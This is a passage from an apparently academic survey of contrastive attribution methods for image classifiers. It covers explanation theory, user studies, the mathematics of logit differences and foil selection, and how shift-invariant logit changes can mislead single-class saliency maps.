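Lipton admits that the Difference Condition is easy to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the mercury fell, so there is no other history from which a corresponding event could be missing.

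A classifier's scores for "zebra" and "elephant" come from one photograph and largely the same active units, so they have almost the same causal history. Contrast-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, borrows the question "why P rather than Q?", but using that question does not give the two scores separate histories.

A unit can contribute different amounts to different classes' logits. Suppose the features for grass add 2 to both the "zebra" and "elephant" logits, while the features for stripes add 5 to "zebra" and 1 to "elephant". The grass doesn't change the difference between the logits, so a contrastive explanation leaves it out, like the war in Hilton's example. The explanation includes the stripes because they put "zebra" ahead by 4, even though they also raise the "elephant" logit. In a network, Lipton's distinction between a present cause and an absent one therefore becomes a matter of degree.

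Numerical contributions also help with two problems that Lipton left open. He had no general rule for deciding which events correspond to each other, but here we can directly compare one feature's contributions to the two logits. He also didn't say what to do when some differences favor one outcome and others favor the other. In that case, we can add up the contributions.

The case of the two invitations is still a useful warning. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, the stripes put "zebra" ahead by 4, and the trunk puts "elephant" ahead by 4. The total is correctly zero, since together these features leave the network with no preference. But a map that displays only the evidence for "zebra" would still show bright stripes, and a user could easily mistake them for the reason "zebra" won.

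A difference of scores leaves out one part of Lipton's account. He thinks that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we are usually interested in Smith alone, and want to know what would have been different about him if he had stayed healthy. For a classifier, the matching question is how the photograph would have to differ for the network to predict "elephant". Zhang and Lim (2021) argue in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* that users want to know which differences in the input would change the outcome, and that a difference between attributions does not tell them. Counterfactual images, made by altering the picture until the predicted class changes, address that question directly.

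### Comparing ordinary maps by eye

People would hardly need a contrastive map if they could find the contrast by comparing several ordinary ones. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested something close to this in 19 online studies with 50 participants each, or 950 people in all. In the main task, participants saw a photograph with four explanations, each for a different class, and picked the class they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The studies left out the class names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

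Two of the four methods tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that collects evidence from small patches of the image and produces a map for each class, whose values add up to that class's score. For these two methods, participants also had to say which class the network had chosen. The table shows how often they were right, separately for photographs the network classified correctly and incorrectly.

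| Maps and photographs | Found the correct class (network right) | Found the correct class (network wrong) | Found the network's choice (network right) | Found the network's choice (network wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, bird species | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

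With Grad-CAM maps of bird images, participants did well when the network was right. When it was wrong, they were no better than chance at finding the correct species, but they identified the network's choice 53.6% of the time. So they could learn something about the network's choice from the maps, but not whether it was correct. On ImageNet photographs, they learned much less.

The BagNet results are more informative about class sensitivity. BagNet always predicts the class with the most strongly activated map, so participants only had to find the reddest of the four maps. They did so in 30% to 50% of cases. Kim and colleagues concluded that BagNet's maps for the leading classes look similar to the human eye. That is a good reason to want a map of the difference between classes, but participants in these studies saw only ordinary single-class maps, side by side.

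Seeing one map at a time did not help people catch errors either. In a separate task with Grad-CAM, participants believed 72.4% of the network's correct bird classifications and 67.2% of its incorrect ones.

Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between participants' choices and automatic measures of how well Grad-CAM locates the object, including the pointing game. A contrastive method may therefore score better in the pointing game without being more useful to people.

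*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding the activation values. These objections mainly concern methods that match parts of an image to patches from training images, and apply little to a choice between four heatmaps.

A map that ignores the class may even do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions, some with attribution maps and some with no explanation. A control group saw maps that marked conspicuous regions without reference to the classifier, and they predicted its decisions less well than people who had no explanation. A map that barely changes with the target class is slightly more informative than those control maps, because it still depends on the network, but it may be little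 more useful to someone who wants to know about one particular class.

More recent user studies of image classifiers still mostly test single-class maps. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants saw one heatmap with the matching masked photograph and tried to name the object, choosing from four classes or "not sure". In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand the decision and how trustworthy the maps made the classification.

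*ProDG* (2026) came closer to a comparison between classes. Participants saw one explanation built from the classes the network activated most strongly and another built from random classes, and picked the one that better matched the photograph. They were less accurate with bird species, which look alike. But the explanations were generated example images rather than maps, and a random class is usually easy to rule out.

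Work on explicitly contrastive explanations of images has tended not to involve users. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives the example that mentioning the spout may be enough to explain why a network classified an image as a teapot rather than a vase. It uses such concepts instead of heatmaps, and judges its explanations by their complexity and robustness. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes maps that explain one class from maps that compare classes, and argues that existing evaluations do not adequately test maps that compare classes. No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested contrastive attribution maps of an image classifier.

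### A contrastive map for voices

Zhang and Lim did put a contrastive attribution map in front of people, though for sound. Their network sorted short recordings of actors into eight emotions. It worked on spectrograms, which are pictures of how strong each frequency is at each moment, so Grad-CAM applies to them as it does to photographs. With map values between 0 and 1, they reduced the value for the target emotion wherever the foil's map was also high:

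$$C = (1 - L^{\text{foil}})\, L^{\text{target}}$$

Suppose one word has a value of 0.8 in the map for "angry" and 0.75 in the map for "fearful". Its contrastive value is 0.2. A second word with 0.6 for "angry" and 0.1 for "fearful" gets 0.54, so it now stands out more. Plain subtraction would give 0.05 and 0.5, so this formula keeps a little more of the evidence the two emotions share. Participants saw the result as a coloured bar alongside the words.

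Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a recording. The others each worked with one of five versions of the system:

- no explanation
- the contrastive bar
- recordings of the same actor saying the same words with other emotions
- those recordings with a description of how the voices differed, for example in loudness or pitch
- all of these explanations together

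Participants had to name the emotion without seeing the network's answer. Those who had the recordings and the descriptions did significantly better than those with no explanation (p = 0.0007). With the recordings alone, the improvement was not significant at Zhang and Lim's strict threshold of 0.005 (p = 0.016). The contrastive bar did not help, and adding it to the recordings and descriptions removed their benefit.

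This result is discouraging, but no group saw an ordinary Grad-CAM bar, so we cannot tell whether the contrast made the bar better or worse. The bar merged all the frequencies at each moment, so it could show people where to listen but not what to listen for. In a preliminary study with 14 people, one participant thought the colours showed the rise and fall of the speaker's tone. Mistakes by the network cannot explain the result, since Zhang and Lim used only recordings it had classified correctly.

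They also compared the two kinds of map in a masking test, which lowered the network's accuracy by 13.7 percentage points for the contrastive map and 14.9 for the ordinary one. One would expect a slightly smaller drop from a map that plays down evidence shared between emotions, but the result gives no sign that the contrastive map showed anything the ordinary one missed.

### Contrast in words

The best evidence that contrastive explanations help people comes from a study of written explanations. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggests pilates. The ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including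 that it is low-intensity and that Natalie likes group activities. The contrastive explanation mentions that many people would choose resistance training, then gives only one reason to prefer pilates, which is that it does more for flexibility.

The AI was a simulation, with a score for each exercise that was a weighted sum of how well it suited the character. To find the contrast, Buçinca and colleagues subtracted the contributions for the two exercises, one feature at a time:

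$$\Delta_d = w_d\, g_d(\text{fact}) - w_d\, g_d(\text{foil})$$

Here $w_d$ is the weight of feature *d*, and $g_d$ measures how well the exercise matches the character on that feature. Features with a difference of zero drop out, and a language model turned the rest into text. The two exercises have different features but share one set of weights. A contrastive attribution also explains a difference of scores, but between two classes that an image network scores by applying different weights to the same features.

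The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. They answered five questions without help, then 14 with whatever support their group received, and then five more without help. Average scores on the last five, adjusted for the first five, were 32% for people who had never had AI support, 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations, and 47% for the best group. That group had seen contrastive explanations whose foil was the answer most people would probably have given, according to a model trained on earlier participants. The gain over ordinary explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but modest.

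People did less well with other foils. They got 41% right when the foil was a random exercise. When it was the answer they had just given, they got 43%, which was not significantly better than with ordinary explanations. So the choice of foil may matter more than the contrastive form itself, although the difference in accuracy between the predicted foil and the random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

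Contrastive explanations did not improve decisions while the AI was helping. Participants chose the best exercise 56% of the time with contrastive explanations that used the predicted foil, and 58% of the time with ordinary explanations. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, both groups followed it in 58% of cases. The design may be partly responsible, because the foil in those cases was even worse than the AI's suggestion, so the comparison still made the AI look right. People who consult an attribution map often want to know whether to believe the network, but participants in this experiment learned about exercise from the contrast without getting any better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

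## What does explaining a difference of two class scores change?

Buçinca and colleagues' simulated AI scored each exercise with a weighted sum, so they could find a contrast by subtracting contributions one feature at a time. A short proof shows that subtraction works for several common attribution methods on image networks too, though this is less obvious because these networks pass their input through many layers. Subtraction also removes the contributions that every class shares.

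### The starting vector

The backward pass for an ordinary map of class A starts from a vector with a 1 for A and a 0 for every other class. For "A rather than B", the vector also has a −1 for B. If the classes are zebra, elephant, horse and lion, the vector for "zebra" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for "zebra rather than elephant" is (1, −1, 0, 0). A comparison with several classes spreads the −1 over them. The rest of the pass is unchanged, so a contrastive gradient map takes no longer to compute than an ordinary one.

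The pass now explains the logit difference $z_A - z_B$. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels their shared denominator, which gives this difference a direct meaning:

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = z_A - z_B$$

If A's logit is 2 higher than B's, A is about 7.4 times as probable as B, whatever the other logits are. If A and B are the only classes, the difference between their logits determines both probabilities. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) prove this in *DiffGradCAM* by rewriting the two-class softmax as $p_A = 1/(1+e^{-(z_A - z_B)})$.

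### Subtracting before or after

The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so the gradient map for $z_A - z_B$ equals A's gradient map minus B's. Multiplying both sides by the pixel value $x_i$ gives the same result for gradient times input. For integrated gradients, the integral also splits into two:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \left(\frac{\partial z_A}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_B}{\partial x_i}\right)dt = \mathrm{IG}_i(z_A) - \mathrm{IG}_i(z_B)$$

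Both gradients inside the integral are taken at the same point on the path, so the two maps must share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues had already made linearity one of their axioms for attribution methods. Linearity requires that if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. A contrast is the case where the weights are 1 and −1.

The baseline still affects the attributions. Suppose A's logit exceeds B's by 2 on the photograph and by 0.4 on the black picture. The contrastive attributions then add up to 1.6, because they explain the change in that difference between the two pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero. For a contrast, a baseline that gives A and B nearly equal logits makes more sense.

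Shapley values, which come from game theory, are linear too. Imagine adding the features of an input one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature arrives:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *d* features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features arrive before feature *i*. If we replace *v* with $v_A - v_B$, the bracket, and therefore the whole sum, splits into a part for A and a part for B. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. It defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in *S*. Expectations are linear, so SHAP values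 split in the same way.

Linearity fails when the method processes each map further. Many gradient maps show only absolute values, and language researchers often do something similar with the gradient norm. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so a word's gradient is also a list, and the norm adds up the absolute values in it. Suppose a word's gradient is (3, −1) for the target and (−1, 3) for the foil. Both norms are 4, so subtracting them gives 0. But the difference of the gradients is (4, −4), which has a norm of 8.

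Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, subtract before taking the norm, which gives 8. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) generally defines a contrastive attribution as the target's attribution minus the foil's, but uses Yin and Neubig's version of the gradient norm, which does not fit that definition.

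A ReLU on the map causes the same problem. Suppose one cell of a Grad-CAM map has a value of −1 for A and −4 for B before the final ReLU. The cell favours A by 3. If software applies the ReLU to each map before subtracting, both values become 0 and the difference disappears. Rescaling each map for display also changes the result. If A's map peaks at 10 and B's at 5, a cell with a value of 5 in both becomes 0.5 in A's map and 1 in B's, so it seems to favour B.

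Where linearity holds, a contrastive map adds no information to the two ordinary maps, provided that those maps keep their signs and original scale. The subtraction does change which contributions remain visible.

### Contributions that every class shares

In an example network with two classes, three features contribute (6, 1, 0) to class A and (6, 0, 0.5) to class B. In an altered version of the network, the third feature contributes an extra 2.5 to each class.

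| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| B, original | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| A − B, original | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, altered | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| B, altered | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| A − B, altered | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both networks give A a probability of 0.62 and B a probability of 0.38, and their contrastive maps are the same. But in A's ordinary map, the third feature has risen from zero to second place. It now ranks above the second feature, the only one that favours A, even though the third feature favours B.

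Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give the general form of this argument. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit:

$$\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde z_c = \nabla z_c + \nabla g$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every image, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. But it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$. For example, if $g(x) = \sum_i m_i x_i$, the pattern *m* is added to the gradient map of every class, so someone could draw any picture into the maps without changing any prediction. The difference $\tilde z_A - \tilde z_B$ and its gradient don't change, because $g$ cancels.

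Maps made from a late layer have the same weakness. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) consider a network whose last step averages each feature map and applies one weight per class. Adding δ to one feature map's weight for every class does not change the probabilities, but it brightens every class's map wherever that feature map is active. Subtracting a large δ can turn positive contributions negative, making previously highlighted regions disappear.

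To fix this, they train a second output branch, in which each class has its own yes-or-no classifier, and draw the maps from that branch. This removes the ambiguity, because each classifier's probability depends on the level of its own score. But the maps then explain the new branch, while the original softmax branch still makes the predictions.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, work with HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient instead of an average. In the networks they consider, the cells of a class's HiResCAM map add up exactly to its logit. They show that adding the same arbitrary grid of numbers to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged. The difference maps $C_{A,k}$, each of which is A's map minus class *k*'s map, stay the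 same and fully determine A's probability:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(-\sum_{i,j} C_{A,k}(i,j)\big)}$$

They needed this result because they were training networks to rely less on backgrounds by penalising attributions outside the object. A network could reduce a penalty on ordinary maps by shifting all of its maps together, without changing its classifications, so they penalised the difference maps instead.

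Setpal and Liu also argue that a region that is zero in all of A's difference maps does not influence the prediction. This holds for a cell in the network's last convolutional layer. But each cell depends on a much larger area of the photograph than its matching patch of pixels, so that patch may still affect the prediction through neighbouring cells.

### A network with misleading maps

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network of this kind. They took VGG19, a 19-layer relative of VGG16 trained on ImageNet, and added one quantity to all of its logits:

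$$t = 10\sum_k A^k_{00}$$

Here $A^k_{00}$ is the upper-left cell of feature map *k* in the last pooling layer. Because *t* is the same for every class, the altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original.

In one photograph, Grad-CAM located a soccer ball on the original network, but on the altered network its map for the same class highlighted the upper left corner. When Lerma and Lucas chose "maze" as the target instead, the original network's map followed the lines painted on the grass, while the altered network's map stayed in the corner. A photograph of a dog gave the same result. Lerma and Lucas show only a few pictures, but the change in the gradients follows from the algebra.

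Further training would not repair the maps. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to *t* is zero. Lerma and Lucas point out that the altered network, trained from the same initial weights, would end up with the same weights as the original. Someone could also put an altered copy in a public model repository, and accuracy tests would not reveal the change.

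A contrastive Grad-CAM map would be unaffected, because *t* cancels before the method computes its weights. Lerma and Lucas used the gradient of the probability instead of the logit, and those maps did not change either. The two remedies are closely related. Their general formula in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) reduces, for two classes, to:

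$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial x} = p_A\, p_B\, \frac{\partial (z_A - z_B)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of a two-class probability is the contrastive gradient multiplied by a single number. When the network gives A a probability of 99.99%, that number is about 0.0001, and the gradient almost vanishes. The gradient of the logit difference is not scaled down this way. With more than two classes, the gradient of A's probability compares A with all the others at once.

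Piland and colleagues tested another form of deception by fine-tuning four ImageNet networks with a method meant to preserve accuracy while making the maps highlight the border of the image. They measured how much each kind of map changed using the mean squared error between the maps before and after fine-tuning, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Their contrastive version of Grad-CAM subtracted the average logit of all the other classes.

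| Network | Grad-CAM | Contrastive version |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 |

The contrast helped a great deal on three networks and not at all on the fourth. Fine-tuning can do more than add the same amount to every logit, so subtraction is not guaranteed to undo its effects. The test also used maps that the attack did not target directly, and an attacker who trained against the contrastive map might well succeed.

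Contrastive gradients also share a weakness of all gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to a function can change its gradient greatly while barely changing its output. Suppose we add 0.001 · sin(10,000*x*) to A's logit alone, where *x* is the value of one pixel. The logit changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient for that pixel can change by 10. B's logit has no such ripple, so subtracting B's gradient doesn't remove the change. Integrated gradients handle this case much better because the ripple's rises and falls largely cancel along the path.

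### Why ordinary maps still make sense

Shift invariance proves only that a network could have arbitrary single-logit maps. In practice, the maps of ordinary networks often highlight recognisable objects, as Grad-CAM did with the cat. Srinivas and Fleuret find this puzzling and propose an explanation.

They treat a classifier as if it also contained a model of what images look like. Suppose $e^{z_c(x)}$ is proportional to the joint probability of image *x* and class *c*. Bayes' rule then gives the usual softmax probabilities, so any classifier can be read this way. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of $z_c$ is the direction in which the image becomes more typical of class *c*. They hypothesize that gradient maps have a clear structure when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images in the class.

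The same reading gives a meaning to the shared function *g*. By the definition of joint probability,

$$z_c(x) = \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x) + \text{constant}$$

The second term measures how typical the image is overall, and it is the same for every class. Adding *g* changes only this term. A single-logit map therefore mixes evidence for the class with features that make the image look typical, while a contrastive map keeps only the evidence for the class.

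Srinivas and Fleuret tested their hypothesis on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained four versions of an 18-layer network:

- an ordinary version
- one with an extra training term that pulled the implicit model towards the data
- one with a term that pushed it away
- one with a penalty on large gradients

They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's mean value and measured accuracy. If a map correctly identifies unimportant pixels, accuracy should fall slowly. The maps from the second and fourth versions did best, and those from the third did worst, as the hypothesis predicts.

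In another experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace in images given to the ordinary network. The maps from the second and fourth versions worked better than the ordinary network's own. This supports the link between density and clear maps, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a particular network. A map can be good at finding unimportant pixels because it reflects what objects look like, even if it comes from a different network. They advise against using single-logit gradients for interpretation where possible.

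They do not know why ordinary training would produce a good implicit model. They generated images by adjusting random inputs to raise a class's logit, then tested whether a separate classifier could recognise them. It recognised 80% of the images from the gradient-penalty version, 73% from the version trained to match the data, 59% from the ordinary network, and 16% from the version pushed away from the data. It is especially puzzling that the gradient-penalty version did better than the one trained to match the data.

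A simpler part of the answer may lie in how networks are trained. The derivative of the usual training loss with respect to logit *c* is $p_c$ minus 1 for the correct class and $p_c$ for every other class. These derivatives add up to zero, so a plain gradient step never changes the average of the classes' last-layer weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that average towards zero. Training cannot remove a shared function that someone has built into the network, as Lerma and Lucas showed, but it doesn't tend to create a large one in the last layer either.

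Measurements by Piland and colleagues fit this account. On the same four networks before the deceptive fine-tuning, subtracting the average of the other logits hardly changed the Grad-CAM maps (mean squared error below 0.001). Subtracting only the strongest competitor's logit changed them far more (0.031 to 0.094). So in ordinary ImageNet networks, all thousand classes seem to share only a small part of a map, but two close competitors can share a large part. That large part may be why both classes beat the other 998.

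### Turning an 8 into a 3

Shift invariance also affects masking tests. If a test records the drop in one logit, part of the drop may come from a change that all the classes share. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy. Another solution is to measure the logit difference, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) did in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, a paper on DeepLIFT.

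They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where it reached 99.2% accuracy. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. For an 8 that should become a 3, they computed each pixel's attribution for both classes and subtracted:

$$S_i^{\text{diff}} = S_i^{(8)} - S_i^{(3)}$$

They erased up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image, starting with the highest differences and skipping any pixel whose difference was not positive. They then measured how far the log-odds had moved from "8" towards "3", and repeated this for 1,000 images. They also tried turning an 8 into a 6.

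This version of DeepLIFT moved the log-odds further than the other backward-pass methods. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using ten steps instead of five made little difference. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly respond to the choice of class, did poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest this is because it discards negative gradients.

Digits suit this test unusually well because an erased pixel has the same value as the blank background, and an 8 without its left-hand strokes looks like an ordinary 3. The usual objection that masking produces unnatural pictures therefore applies less to digits than to photographs. But erasing can only remove strokes, so the test could not have turned a 3 into an 8.

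Lundberg and Lee repeated the conversion from 8 to 3 on only 20 images and included SHAP. They found that methods closer to true Shapley values changed the log-odds more. The comparison was not quite even, because the DeepLIFT maps explained a normalised version of the logits while the SHAP maps explained the model's output.

In both experiments, every method ranked the pixels by a difference between two classes. The results show which methods produce useful differences, but not whether a difference works better than the map for "8" alone, because neither experiment ranked pixels by that map.

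### Swapping the two classes

Reversing the comparison turns the starting vector (1, −1) into (−1, 1). For a linear method, this changes only the sign of each attribution. In the three-feature example, the map for "A rather than B" is (0, 1, −0.5), and the map for "B rather than A" is (0, −1, 0.5). Because of this property, called antisymmetry, one map with a different colour for each sign is enough for both comparisons.

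The property disappears if the method discards signs. Yin and Neubig's gradient norm is 8 in the earlier example whichever class comes first, so it shows which words affect the choice but not which class they favour. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes a logit difference to concepts that software extracts from the network. It uses integrated gradients because an earlier method, based on variance, could give only non-negative scores.

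A contrastive attribution doesn't show how a feature affects each class score separately. An attribution of +1 for "zebra rather than elephant" could come from a feature that adds 1 to "zebra" and nothing to "elephant", one that adds nothing to "zebra" and subtracts 1 from "elephant", or one that adds 6 to "zebra" and 5 to "elephant". The ordinary attribution maps for the two classes distinguish these cases.

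Antisymmetry also makes it easy to overrate contrastive maps. If software shows only positive values, "zebra rather than elephant" and "elephant rather than zebra" can never highlight the same pixel. The two pictures will look completely different even if the original maps were almost identical and their difference is mostly noise. A measure that ignores signs, like the rank correlation Gibaru and Nyiri used, would give the two signed maps a perfect similarity of 1.00. Both results follow from the subtraction alone, whatever the network has learned. A more useful test is to alter the highlighted pixels and check whether the logit difference moves in the direction their signs indicate.

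## Which alternatives should the class be compared with?

In a network with a thousand classes, each target class has 999 possible foils. Someone who asks "why zebra rather than elephant?" has picked one, but many users only ask "why zebra?", so a contrastive method must select the foils itself.

There are four common choices. Suppose the target class is "zebra", and the network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.60, "elephant" 0.30 and "lion" 0.10. The table shows the starting vector for each choice.

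| "Zebra" compared with | Zebra | Elephant | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a named foil (here "lion") | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| the strongest rival | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| the average of all others | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| rivals weighted by probability | 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Every row adds up to zero, so all four choices cancel whatever the classes share equally. Some also remove more than others of what "zebra" shares with one particular rival.

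When the user names the foil, the map shows exactly the contrast they asked about. But if they asked about lions, it doesn't show why the network rejected "elephant", which scored much closer to the chosen class.

Comparing the target with its strongest rival ties the contrast directly to the prediction, because the target must outscore that class to be predicted. However, this contrast leaves out every other class, and when two rivals have almost equal scores, a tiny change to the image can switch which one is the foil and so change the whole map.

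Averaging the contrast over all the other classes gives a class with a one-in-a-million chance the same weight as the runner-up. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed an early version for DeepLIFT that subtracts the mean contribution over all *n* classes from the target class's contribution. Their mean includes the target class, so the result is the average contrast multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the two maps look the same once software has rescaled them.

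Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed the weighted contrast. If $\phi_s$ is the ordinary map for class *s*, the weighted map for target *t* is

$$\phi_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{z_k}} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

Each rival's weight is its share of the probability not assigned to the target. The elephant has 0.30 of the remaining 0.40, so its weight is 0.75.

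One of their examples is a photograph of a bird that a network labelled "groove-billed ani" with a probability of 0.484, ahead of "fish crow" with 0.251 and "shiny cowbird" with 0.182. The strongest-rival map for the ani compares it only with the crow. In the weighted contrast, the crow gets 49% of the weight, the cowbird 35%, and all other species together 16%. The bird's head counted towards both the ani and the cowbird. The weighted maps showed that it counted more towards the cowbird, a difference the strongest-rival maps could not show.

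The weights change with the target. If we explain "lion" instead, zebra gets a weight of 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, and elephant gets 0.33. A weighted map for an unchosen class is therefore mostly a comparison with the class the network chose. If the network is 98% sure of "zebra", the weighted map for any other class is almost exactly that class's map minus the zebra map.

### The gradient of a probability

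These weights also arise without anyone choosing them, from the gradient of the target's softmax probability. Write $p_t = e^{z_t}/S$, where *S* is the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all classes. Raising the target's own logit changes both the numerator and *S*, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = \frac{e^{z_t}S - e^{z_t}e^{z_t}}{S^2} = p_t(1-p_t)$$

Raising a rival's logit changes only *S*:

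$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_s} = -\frac{e^{z_t}e^{z_s}}{S^2} = -p_t\,p_s$$

These derivatives are the starting vector for a backward pass from the probability. In the example they are 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 for the zebra, −0.60 × 0.30 = −0.18 for the elephant and −0.60 × 0.10 = −0.06 for the lion. Dividing all three by 0.24 gives (1, −0.75, −0.25), the last row of the table. The chain rule shows that this always happens:

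$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s\neq t}\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\,\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x}\right]$$

The bracketed term is the weighted contrast, so a user can get it from a single backward pass by explaining the probability instead of the logit. Wang and Wang prove this for gradients and extend it to other linear methods, including gradient times input and Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. Iwana and colleagues had already started LRP from the same vector in 2019.

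Wang and Wang's argument for integrated gradients is less convincing. They point out that in a ReLU network without bias terms, integrated gradients from a black baseline equal gradient times input. This holds for logits, which grow in proportion as the image brightens from black and so have constant gradients along the path, but not for probabilities. At the black end, every logit is zero and all classes are equally probable, so the weights on the other classes are those of the average contrast. The weights reach their final values only at the end of the path, and integrated gradients of the probability mix all the weights along the way.

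### Removing the factor that vanishes

As in the two-class case, the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ changes only the strength of the map, which fades when the class's probability is close to 0 or 1. The factor is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 0.5.

This matters when someone compares the strength of maps from different images. For example, *Deep Relevance Regularization*, a 2019 paper on typing tumours from mass spectrometry data, describes a method that penalises a network during training for spreading relevance over too many inputs. If the output were a probability, the penalty would fall most heavily on samples with a probability near 50%, although these difficult samples need the most flexibility. The paper therefore recommends using logits.

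Another solution keeps the contrast and drops the factor. The odds of the target class are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, and their logarithm is

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log\sum_{s\neq t}e^{z_s}$$

because the shared denominator *S* cancels. The derivative is 1 for the target's logit and $-\alpha_s$ for each rival's. So the log-odds give exactly the weighted contrast, at full strength however sure the network is. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) derived the same formula for a related reason. Several of the image crops in that work had probabilities so close to 1 that the probabilities barely distinguished them, while the log-odds have no upper limit.

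The log probability lies between the two. It is the negative of the usual training loss for class *t*, so its gradient shows how each pixel affects that loss. The table compares the three outputs for the zebra.

| Output explained | Starting vector | Factor | When the factor vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_t$ | (0.24, −0.18, −0.06) | $p_t(1-p_t)$ | $p_t$ near 0 or 1 |
| $\log p_t$ | (0.40, −0.30, −0.10) | $1-p_t$ | $p_t$ near 1 |
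| $\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$ | (1, −0.75, −0.25) | 1 | never |

When an unchosen class has a very low probability, the map for $\log p_t$ is almost at full strength, while the map for $p_t$ is nearly zero. Both maps fade as the probability of a class approaches 1.

In a few preliminary tests, Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities in place of plain probabilities. The maps were almost indistinguishable with Grad-CAM but differed with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that collects gradients over a series of images between a baseline and the real image. Both results follow from the algebra, because the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ at any single image only by a factor. Rescaling the map removes that factor in Grad-CAM, which uses one image, but not in RSI Grad-CAM, where the factor changes from image to image.

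The log-odds also work for a group of classes. ImageNet splits dogs into many breeds, for example, but a user may only want to know why the network classified an image as a dog. The first term then becomes the logarithm of a sum over the group, and the second covers all classes outside it. For "zebra or elephant rather than lion", the starting vector is (0.67, 0.33, −1).

### Logits or probabilities?

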